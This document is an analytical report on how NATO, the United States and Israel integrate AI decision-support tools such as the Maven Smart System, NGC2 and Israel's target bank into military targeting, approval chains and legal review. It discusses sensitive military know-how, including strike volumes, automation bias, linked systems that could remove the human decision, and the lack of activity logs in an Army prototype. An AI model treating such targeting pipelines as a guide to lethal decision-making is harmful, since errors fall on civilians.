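# How states build AI targeting into military command, communications and alliances

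## How a target becomes a strike, and who decides

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to act against, rank the choices and match a weapon or some other means to each. For most of its history, staff did this work with maps, photographs, lists and long meetings. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of it. Software finds vehicles in satellite images, merges reports from different sensors, ranks possible targets and proposes a weapon for each. States that have built these tools into their forces differ in which commander may approve a strike, where the data ends up, which networks carry it and how much of it allies can see.

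Much of the interest in AI targeting comes from the number of targets in a large war. In counter-terrorism campaigns, a headquarters might plan one operation every few weeks and deal with several fleeting targets a day, whereas a war between large armies can produce hundreds of targets a day. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day. They also cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the campaign that the US and Israel opened against Iran on 28 February 2026. Targeting procedure may have changed less than the tools. One senior policymaker told the researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different", although they found no consensus on this within British defence.

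### One launcher, from first detection to assessment

NATO, the alliance of 32 North American and European states, publishes its procedure in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which divides the targeting cycle into six phases. To see what happens in each phase, suppose a NATO force is at war with a state that fires ballistic missiles from lorries.

The cycle starts with the intent and guidance phase, before anyone has seen a specific target. The North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide together, approves broad classes of target, such as missile forces. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who heads NATO's operations, then passes objectives and limits to the commander of the joint task force, the headquarters that runs the campaign. An annex to the operation plan records who may approve what.

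On a Monday, a radar satellite picks up a long vehicle beside a warehouse at the edge of a town, and target development begins. Analysts establish what the vehicle is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. They also work out how losing it would affect the enemy's missile force and how the enemy might compensate. Intelligence staff at least one level above the task force coordinate a check of the file's accuracy. A board under the task force commander then validates the vehicle, a missile launcher, as a target, confirming that a strike would serve the campaign and comply with the law, and that the sources are credible. The launcher goes on the joint target list, which does not authorize a strike. If the board had attached conditions, such as a ban on daytime strikes, the launcher would have gone on the restricted target list, which does not authorize one either.

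In capabilities analysis, specialists measure the launcher's coordinates precisely enough for a guided weapon, select a suitable munition and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. NATO relies on its member states for all three tasks. In the commander's decision phase, the task force commander weighs the launcher against the other targets on the list and approves a prioritised version, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and sea commands. During mission planning and execution, the air command schedules a strike for Thursday night.

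On Thursday morning the launcher drives away. Until now the staff have been doing deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners have identified and located in advance, often by days or weeks. They must now switch to dynamic targeting, which covers targets found or located during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The launcher is also a time-sensitive target, one of a few kinds that the commander names in advance because they matter so much, and stay exposed so briefly, that they justify diverting sensors and aircraft from other work and may justify more risk. The label marks urgency, so forces can strike these targets through either deliberate or dynamic targeting. NATO tells commanders to keep the categories few, because priorities lose their meaning when there are too many.

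Dynamic targeting follows a shorter chain within the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. A drone finds a vehicle of the right shape in an orchard. Other sensors fix its position and help to confirm what it is. One sensor stays on the launcher to track it and the movement of civilians around it. In the "target" step, staff estimate civilian harm again, check the restrictions, confirm that no friendly forces are in the way, choose the weapon and obtain final approval. An aircraft then engages the target. Exploiting the strike might mean following the support lorries back to their depot. Work that took three days at the first attempt now has to be done in perhaps twenty minutes.

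The cycle ends with assessment. Staff ask whether the weapon damaged the launcher, whether the launcher can still fire and whether the enemy's missile force as a whole has weakened. They should also find out at this stage if the vehicle was a decoy. They record harm to civilians and recommend either striking again or removing the launcher from the target list. The cycle does not cover close combat, and nothing in it limits self-defence.

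### Who may approve the strike

Final approval belongs to whoever holds *target engagement authority*, the power to approve a strike on a given kind of target. In NATO's sample matrix for time-sensitive targets, a component commander (the head of the air, land or sea part of the force) may approve a strike on a dangerous air-defence system. A strike on a loaded ballistic missile launcher needs approval from the task force commander, and an attack on the enemy's political leaders needs approval from the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). Each row also sets how much civilian harm the commander may accept and who must help confirm the target's identity.

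The general rule is to delegate strike decisions to "the lowest practical level". But a commander also has to weigh the political consequences of a mistake, so some decisions stay at the top of government. At the other extreme, when aircraft support troops in contact with the enemy, a commander on the ground may delegate authority for a specific attack to the controller who talks to the pilot, though the commander remains responsible for the weapon.

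Whoever holds the authority must follow the *rules of engagement*, the directions on when and how military units may use force. The Council approves these rules for NATO operations. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law, but they cannot permit anything the law prohibits.

A separate chain of approval governs expected civilian harm. The Council authorises a level of expected harm for the operation, SACEUR passes that authority down but may keep part of it, and the task force commander may delegate authority for lower levels to the components. Certified analysts estimate the harm using a US method, since NATO has none. They can often lower the estimate by changing the weapon or the hour of the attack. If the estimate for the launcher in the orchard still exceeds what the task force commander may accept, the commander has to refer the strike upward or wait for the launcher to move.

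A state that lends aircraft to an allied operation keeps its own approval process alongside the alliance's. It can attach national caveats, which limit what its forces or data may do, and its representative can veto their part in a particular strike. The pilot's government can therefore refuse an attack that the task force commander has approved.

The *no-strike list* names places and objects that forces must not attack, because the law protects them or because the alliance has decided to spare them as a matter of policy. Under the doctrine's wording, a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post loses its place on the list only if it has stopped working as a hospital. The US recorded a reservation to that passage in 2021, arguing that military use ends the protection even if the original function continues, since otherwise an enemy could shield a headquarters by leaving a few patients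 in the building. Germany also objected to the doctrine's treatment of objects with both civilian and military uses. Allies therefore disagree about when an entry lapses, and any program that screens targets against a no-strike list has to apply somebody's interpretation.

Legal advisers take part from the first stages of target development. They review targets, request more intelligence when they need it and tell the commander what the law and the mandate allow, but they do not make the decision. NATO requires staff to keep formal records of the decision and the legal advice, especially when they validate targets and when the commander approves them.

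### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its main duties on people rather than procedures. Whoever approves or carries out a strike must distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, and the attacker must choose means and methods that avoid or at least reduce that harm. The attacker, including a pilot who has been given an approved target, must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

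Two points in these rules are important for AI. First, the approved harm level is not the legal test. A strike can fall within the number the Council has authorised and still be excessive for the advantage this launcher offers, so the commander has to weigh the expected harm against that advantage each time. Second, the estimate can assist that judgement but cannot replace it.

The law judges commanders on the facts available to them and on those they should reasonably have obtained, and "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. Software that calls up a second sensor's view in seconds makes another check practicable. But if software also enables a pace of hundreds of targets a day, that pace can make the same check look impracticable.

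Allies also disagree about what to presume when an object's use is in doubt. Under NATO's text, a commander must presume that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The US rejected that presumption in its reservations, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. A 70 per cent confidence score on a warehouse therefore means something different to a commander who must presume civilian use than to one who need not.

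### Where AI enters

Software can do some of the work in most steps of the launcher's story. Detection is the most familiar example. Direction-finding equipment can pick up dozens of radio and radar sources at once, and ground radar scores of moving vehicles and people. Tollast and colleagues consider a British brigade facing a Russian combined arms army. One such army recently included 170 drone crews, and the headquarters of its divisions and support units alone could add another 40 to 45 targets, counting fall-back sites. No staff can inspect all of this by eye in the time available.

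Data fusion combines separate detections of the same object. Signals reveal a moving unit quickly, but direction finding loses accuracy at long range and can be misled by false emissions. Satellite images show more but often arrive late. A program that links the two can show the staff that the emitter and the vehicle are probably the same launcher. Ranking software then orders the results by the commander's priorities, and matching software proposes a weapon for each target. Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web would also match sensors to targets automatically, so the system might decide which drone takes a second look. Finally, software drafts plans by comparing courses of action, allocating aircraft and estimating effects.

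Much of this process now happens on shared platforms, such as the Maven Smart System that US forces and NATO use. Previously, large staffs moved data by hand between separate systems. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) describe the change as a move from AI inside single weapons to AI in the planning and command of whole operations.

Computers in targeting are not new, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Older programs, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. Systems that learn from data can adapt to new surroundings, but it is often hard to trace how they reached a result. A commander would find it much harder to reconstruct the grounds for "probable launcher, priority two" than to check a range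 calculation by hand.

All these tools are *decision-support systems*, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The distinction depends on whether a person makes the final decision, however sophisticated the software is, so a simple mine-like device may count as an autonomous weapon while a very capable planning system does not.

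When support systems are linked, it can become unclear whether they still only support human decisions. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates a satellite detection, processes the image on board and sends coordinates straight to an artillery unit. If the gun fires as soon as it receives them, no human has taken part, even though each component looks like support on its own. Nadibaidze and colleagues also consider the word "support" too generous, because such systems can weaken a person's judgement as well as help it. One way they can weaken it is through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

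### A measure for comparing states

Comparing national arrangements requires a measure that does not depend on any state's vocabulary. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006), a book from a US Defense Department research programme, offers one with three dimensions. These are the allocation of decision rights (whose choice is authoritative on a given matter, under given conditions), the distribution of information (who has it), and the patterns of interaction (who can communicate with whom, and how well). Alberts and Hayes wrote partly to promote spreading decision rights widely, but their measure can be used without sharing that preference.

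Decision rights, patterns of interaction and the distribution of information all influence one another. Alberts and Hayes give decision rights the most weight because they shape who talks to whom, and the two together largely determine where information goes. But a force can share information widely without delegating authority, for example by giving every battalion the same map while still requiring every strike request to go to the top. Network-centric warfare, a US concept of the 1990s, held that units with a shared picture of the situation could coordinate their own actions, but Alberts and Hayes note that it did not directly address who had the right to decide.

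Data and authority can thus be centralised separately, which gives four arrangements. The table applies them to the launcher in the orchard.

| | Higher headquarters approves | Lower units may approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher headquarters builds and holds the combined picture** | *Hierarchical command:* headquarters identifies the launcher, approves the strike and orders a unit to carry it out. | *Central data, delegated authority:* headquarters identifies the launcher and passes the picture down; a lower commander approves the strike. |
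| **Lower units build the picture and share it with one another** | *Shared data, central authority:* a drone team finds the launcher and alerts its neighbours, but all of them wait for approval from above. | *Distributed command:* the drone team alerts its neighbours, and a commander among them approves the strike within set limits. |

The case for the top left corner rests on scarce resources and the wider consequences of local decisions. Tollast and colleagues warn that fast, decentralised targeting may wear an enemy down without defeating it. Units that hunt the drone crews in front of them can draw sensors away from the rail yards and bridges that supply those crews. Junior commanders also have longer-range weapons than they used to, so their decisions may have strategic effects.

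The case for the bottom right corner depends on how quickly the situation changes. Alberts and Hayes accept that central decisions suit slow, familiar problems, where a headquarters has time to optimise, but argue that they get in the way when the situation shifts quickly. The launcher example partly supports both sides. The launcher may move before a long approval chain is complete, but the unit that sees it may not know about the three others that matter more.

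Each of the four depends on communication to work as designed. Two headquarters need a link, systems that can exchange data, staffs who understand the same terms in the same way, and a willingness on both sides to share. Enemies deliberately attack these links. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), a US Air Force major's article on command in contested conditions, describes competitors who seek to disrupt the information, communications and decision-making on which American forces depend.

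Military writing on the subject often draws on *mission command*, an older idea that readers can easily mistake for a separate arrangement for approving strikes. It is a way of giving orders in which the superior states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. Alberts and Hayes find that this works when subordinates understand the intent and the options, are highly competent and trust one another. Their favourite example is Nelson, who met his captains several times before Trafalgar to discuss the plan. Mission command does not in itself give a subordinate target engagement authority. An officer ordered to stop missile fire from a valley may choose the route, the timing and the units, but still need a general's approval for a strike beside a clinic.

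The formula *centralised control, decentralised execution* comes from air forces. Aircraft are always scarce, so one headquarters ranks the targets and allocates the aircraft, while the units carry out the missions and adjust the details. NATO handles time-sensitive targets this way, with the task force always coordinating and the components carrying out the strikes. The formula does not specify who approves the strikes. An air force may treat approval as control and keep it at the top, or treat it as part of execution and delegate it, so two air forces that use the same formula can belong in different columns of the table.

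A force's written doctrine may therefore be a poor guide to its position. Alberts and Hayes want to know where an organisation actually operates, which can vary by task and by hour. When an enemy ambushes a unit, its commander acts first and informs headquarters afterwards. In the meantime, decision rights have moved to the commander, even if the operation plan assigns them elsewhere.

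## The United States: one shared platform, with strike decisions delegated

The United States aims to centralize data while delegating strike decisions. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a platform from the US software company Palantir that puts data from many sensors on one map and lets staff take a target from first detection to strike order. The Pentagon's wider aim, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services and with allies.

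### The case for a common picture

MSS grew out of Project Maven, which began as a response to a shortage of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and satellite images added to the backlog. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. In 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a team under Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, to apply AI to the backlog. Google joined as an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

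Analysts also lost time moving data around. Cukor later said they had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis, where someone reads data from one system and types it into another.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped turn a tool for sorting video into one for managing targets. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises began in 2020 around a table in the basement of the corps headquarters, according to the Pentagon. According to Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), developers worked in 90-day cycles and soldiers tested the results, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse after the weather changed, they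 worked with the developers to improve it. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project more by how efficient its targeting was than by software milestones. C4ISRNET reported that he later took the approach to Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

The argument for delegation follows from the shared map. Without it, a unit at the front may not know about more important targets elsewhere. With the corps's picture on the same screen, a junior officer can see those targets, and the corps can see what the officer is about to do. The Pentagon included something close to this in its CJADC2 requirements in October 2024. According to GAO, they include the ability to distribute control, manage rules of engagement, issue orders in the style of mission command and monitor the outcome. General Gregory Guillot of Northern Command made a similar case for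 sharing between headquarters. In Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*, he hopes MSS will help to "eliminate the lines on the map that separate combatant commands".

Visibility can also work against delegation. A general who can watch every pending strike can more easily take over the decision.

### From the president to the unit that fires

Under federal law, the operational chain of command runs from the president to the defence secretary and then to the commanders of the 11 combatant commands, unless the president directs otherwise. Seven of these commands cover regions, and the other four provide services such as transport across all regions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president and the secretary but does not command forces. The departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force prepare forces and supply them to the combatant commands.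 In the Iran war, the chain ran through Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. A combatant commander usually works through component commanders for air, land and sea, who direct the squadrons, ships and artillery units that strike.

Each level's authority to approve strikes varies by campaign. Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The secretary can reserve other decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Within such limits, the combatant commander may keep target engagement authority or delegate it according to the kind of target and the expected harm, much as in NATO's matrix. The US keeps its current rules of engagement secret, so outsiders cannot establish how far down Central Command delegated approval in the Iran war.

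In the version of Scarlet Dragon that Probasco describes, an operator chooses a target and MSS sends a strike request through the chain of command for approval. MSS also limits what each user sees according to role and clearance. The same request could stop with a brigade commander or continue to a four-star general, depending on who holds the authority, so the software's design does not show how far the US delegates strike decisions. The evidence for delegation is therefore mostly doctrine and stated aims, with little public information about who approved which strikes.

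### How MSS takes a detection to a strike

Suppose Central Command were looking for the launcher in the orchard. MSS would draw on drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, which Project Maven develops separately from MSS, would search the images and put a yellow box around any object that resembled a launcher. An analyst would then review and validate the label.

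Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next steps in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a few mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a formal detection and moved it into a workflow, where the software proposed courses of action. An algorithm can rank the available aircraft or other weapons, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then selects one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Stanley said staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

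Validating the label and approving the strike are separate steps. An analyst can correctly confirm that the yellow box contains a launcher without knowing whether a family has moved into the farmhouse beside it. MSS can show civilian populations and friendly forces on the same map, but a commander still has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes an anonymous former senior defence official, who said it would be "a big deal" if forces began to conduct targeting on the platform itself, instead of using it to propose targets for people to review. Stanley's demonstration, in which one system handled both detection and the strike order, suggests that this change is well under way. But a former official who had seen it rejected the conclusion that AI was running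 the war.

The newest addition to MSS is language models, which Palantir connects through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Staff can query documents they have uploaded, consult assistants that have access to the organisation's own data, and build new functions without writing code. Another tool helps process requests to share intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can process thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Klare writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that commanders can also generate lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists within minutes of receiving damage reports. The language model was Anthropic's Claude until the company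 fell out with the Pentagon over how Claude could be used.

Much of the public detail about these tools comes from Palantir, which has an interest in presenting them well. For example, a 2023 demonstration of an analyst questioning an AI assistant about a battlefield showed functions that the company still planned to build.

### What the performance figures measure

Manson reported that Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. The figure is good evidence that MSS can connect previously separate systems, but not that the data is recent or the sources are independent. Many feeds can repeat the same outdated database entry, and outdated intelligence is the most likely explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

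In the best-known comparison, Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using MSS, matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team attended one development exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system. The result supports the claim that software can replace a great deal of searching and retyping, but the corps achieved it in exercises, whereas the Iraq cell faced a real enemy. The count of 20 also excludes the people who build and maintain the software, which drew on at least 21 companies. The comparison covers efficiency but includes no error rate for either cell.

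Output in real operations has been lower than the Army's ambitions. GAO reports that a targeting team from the corps processed 55 targets a day in support of a contingency operation, and that officials thought advanced AI tools could raise this to 5,000 a day. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If the 20 members of a cell split these decisions among themselves and did nothing else, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

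CSIS credits MSS with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Central Command had already claimed a tenfold increase before the war, in an estimate that GAO recorded in April 2025, and attributed it to data-sharing tools from a series of Pentagon experiments. For comparison with the opening day, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials' count of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days.

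| Period of the Iran war | Targets struck | Average per day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | 500 | Terrill, citing officials |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 | Klare, citing the White House |

After the first day, the rate fell to about 330 targets a day and stayed near that level, if all three totals are based on the same definition of a target. Forces usually open a campaign with deliberate targeting, so the first 1,000 targets may reflect planning before the war as much as fast software. The later rate probably also depended on the supply of aircraft and munitions. None of the totals separates targets that MSS found from those already on a list.

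They are also a poor measure of accuracy. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate, but the New York Times and other outlets reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed.

The figure for language models is the weakest. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would make targeting 50 times faster, far more than Central Command has claimed.

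### From experiment to permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a *program of record* by the end of September. That status gives MSS a dedicated budget line and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. In the memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, Feinberg described AI-enabled decision-making as the cornerstone of the strategy for CJADC2.

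Since 2022, NGA had produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) had paid for the MSS licences and managed the system's text functions. Feinberg moved the administration and oversight of MSS to the CDAO, and asked for a plan that might later place it in a new CJADC2 programme office. In the memo, he promised rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability.

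Probasco told DefenseScoop that the new status would push the services to organise training and maintenance, which they had neglected. But Probasco thought Maven had succeeded because it had "very little structure", and worried that a formal programme might stifle it. The former senior official who had warned about targeting on the platform was concerned that the Pentagon would be tied to Palantir for a decade if the company made MSS the main command platform.

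Spending on MSS has grown quickly. The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In August 2026 another memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027, according to *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026). For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion to cover both MSS and a companion system for managing battles, the Joint Fires Network.

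By March 2026 every combatant command used MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September, Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Mazol also called computing power one of the department's biggest constraints, because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

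The Marine Corps used to restrict MSS to certain units and to the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October 2026, authorised Marines at any level of command can have accounts on every network they may use (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). Many users have little to do with strikes. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes work on logistics, readiness and budgeting, so the growth in accounts is a poor guide to how many people choose or approve targets.

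Outsiders now have more difficulty seeing the promised lines of accountability. In autumn 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that Pentagon spokespeople then declined to confirm who directs the MSS programme. The office's website now names only its top two officials. Vincent's report, from late November, does not establish whether MSS became a program of record by the deadline.

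### What the auditors found

When the Pentagon launched the effort behind CJADC2 in 2019, it spoke of connecting every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that idea as unrealistic. In January 2023 GAO found that the department had not defined which existing systems would contribute or what new capabilities it needed. By April 2025 the department had written requirements, but GAO still found no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects fitted into the plan.

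The chain of command helps to explain this. The services buy most of the equipment, while the combatant commands fight with it, and each has reasons to solve its own problem first. GAO listed separate data-sharing projects at eight combatant commands, as well as in the Army, Navy and Air Force.

CDAO officials also told GAO that the department would never have a single data repository or integration layer. The common picture is therefore assembled from many databases, and the owner of each can restrict what it shows. Intelligence agencies often do not share their data with the wider department. Military departments can classify information, but that authority does not let them move it between classification levels, and officials blamed such transfers for some of the longest delays. Two officers may therefore open the same map and see different targets. This weakens the argument for delegation,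 which depends on the junior officer seeing what headquarters sees.

Several organisations also told GAO that they feared dependence on one supplier, because the CDAO relied on a single contractor's AI software in its experiments. The spread of MSS since then has probably reduced the duplication that GAO criticised, but it has deepened this dependence. GAO recommended a framework for investment, a way to share lessons from experiments and a plan to deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first. GAO's website lists all three as open.

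### The Army's own system

Alongside MSS, the Army is developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which it wants to be mobile enough for field units. Executive Gov describes four layers: applications, data, computing infrastructure, and the transport links that carry the data. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions have tested versions of it. *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) reports that artillery crews from the 4th Division took part in a live-fire exercise in February 2026 that demonstrated the system's Artillery Execution Suite.

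The early prototype had serious weaknesses in access control. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising it, wrote in an internal memo on 5 September 2025: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Stone, who saw the memo for Reuters, reports that Chiulli also could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the data, and the system kept no activity log, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*. Chiulli told the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an intruder could probably gain lasting, undetected access.

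These faults matter more in a targeting system than in an office network. A commander who delegates approval needs to be able to find out afterwards who confirmed a detection or changed coordinates, and nobody can establish that without a log.

BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and that Palantir said its own platform had no vulnerabilities. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said most of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, though one application still needed work. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. Security teams also scanned software continuously, and Army Cyber Command carried out assessments alongside the tests. All these assurances come from the Army or its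 suppliers, and scanning code for flaws does not show whether the system now records who did what.

After a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand beyond the two test divisions. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th, called the system "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that some parts might not go forward. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (August 2026) called for better schedule and cost information. The Army had requested $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone but had no estimate of the full cost or detailed schedule showing which units would receive the system and when, as MeriTalk reported. Until the rollout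 is complete, some divisions will share data through NGC2 while others rely on older systems.

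## Israel: a central staff that produces targets in advance

Israel does much of its targeting work before a war begins. Its intelligence staffs keep a *target bank*, a stock of files on places and people that the military may want to strike, and add to it once fighting starts. In peacetime, analysts can spend weeks establishing what a building is, planners can choose a suitable bomb and lawyers can object, so commanders have finished files to use when war comes. The staffs use AI to enlarge the bank, but the military maintains that officers still approve every target and every strike.

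### Why Israel built the bank

The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, published in March 2026, traces Israel's practice of preparing targets in advance to the Yom Kippur war of 1973, when Soviet-made air defences inflicted heavy losses on Israel's aircraft. The air force then began to collect data on missile batteries systematically, which contributed to its victory over Syria in 1982. In 2006, during a 34-day war with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, generals complained that they had run out of prepared targets. Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, extended the method to targets of every kind. Eventually the chief of staff had a bound volume of targets belonging to Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, and could choose a target within minutes of a rocket launch.

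The target bank still ran out in long operations. +972 Magazine's investigation *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Some recalled that the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

In 2019 the military set up a targets directorate, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 operation, compared with 50 a year previously. DefenseMirror's *The Truth About Israel’s “Gospel”* quotes him more fully, including his statement that forces attacked half of those targets.

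| Operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

These totals, which +972 Magazine compiled, jumped in 2023, when forces roughly tripled the daily rate and kept it up for five weeks. They did not jump in 2021, when the military first used its AI tools at scale.

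### From nomination to approval

The Military Intelligence Directorate builds most of the target bank. Its Unit 8200 intercepts communications and develops much of the software. According to ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran*, hundreds of people work in targeting teams, each of which combines analysts from several units and covers one category, such as senior commanders or missile stockpiles. In wartime the teams reorganise as a "Target Center" and update the target files. The regional commands and the air force also develop planned targets, which the air force strikes.

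The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published an account of the procedure and updated it in October 2026. In this account, a trained analyst identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander, not the intelligence officer, then decides whether to strike after assessing the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that attack.

The fullest outside description of the legal review dates from 2015, when the IDF invited two American experts on the law of war, Schmitt and Merriam, to observe its work. Their paper, *The Tyranny of Context*, describes how military lawyers mark each planned target "approved", "conditional" or "not approved". A condition might be that aircraft attack a bridge only at night. Forces may not attack a "not approved" target, so Israeli lawyers have more power than their American counterparts. A former US commander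 told The Economist that an American lawyer explains the consequences of a strike but does not forbid it.

Planners then choose the weapon and the angle of attack. They also mark "dead space", such as an empty lot, into which an operator can divert a guided missile if civilians appear. Before the strike, staff check again that the target is valid. A senior officer at air force headquarters usually makes the final decision, and politicians may take part if the strike is especially sensitive. The Algemeiner's *The IDF’s Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (2023), a sympathetic account, reports that the whole process takes between minutes and an hour and that pilots must verify the target independently. Schmitt and Merriam, however, were told that pilots can abort an attack but may rely on the operations centre unless they see something that raises doubt.

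The air force fits the hierarchical model, but ground divisions delegate a good deal of authority. Each division can set up several attack cells, small teams that pursue a particular threat or cover a particular area. The cell's commander approves strikes that fall within the rules of engagement and refers others up the chain of command. Lawyers help write the rules and advise the division commander, but they do not sit in the cells.

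The procedure that Schmitt and Merriam observed exempted most targets that the attack cells found during the fighting from vetting by military lawyers. Former legal officers recalled conflicts in which such targets soon made up nearly all the work. This exemption was much wider than the one described in a common defence of the Israeli system. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) maintains that military lawyers vet every target except when troops under direct attack need immediate air support.

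The reviews do stop some strikes. Defence sources told ynet that officers had rejected hundreds of potential targets in Gaza because of expected civilian harm or the possible presence of hostages. The rejection rate can't be calculated without the number of targets submitted.

### What the three systems do

*Fire Factory* helps plan air strikes. According to the Mediterranean research institute IEMed (2025), Israel first used the system in combat during the 2021 operations against Gaza, when it analysed large amounts of data to speed up planning.

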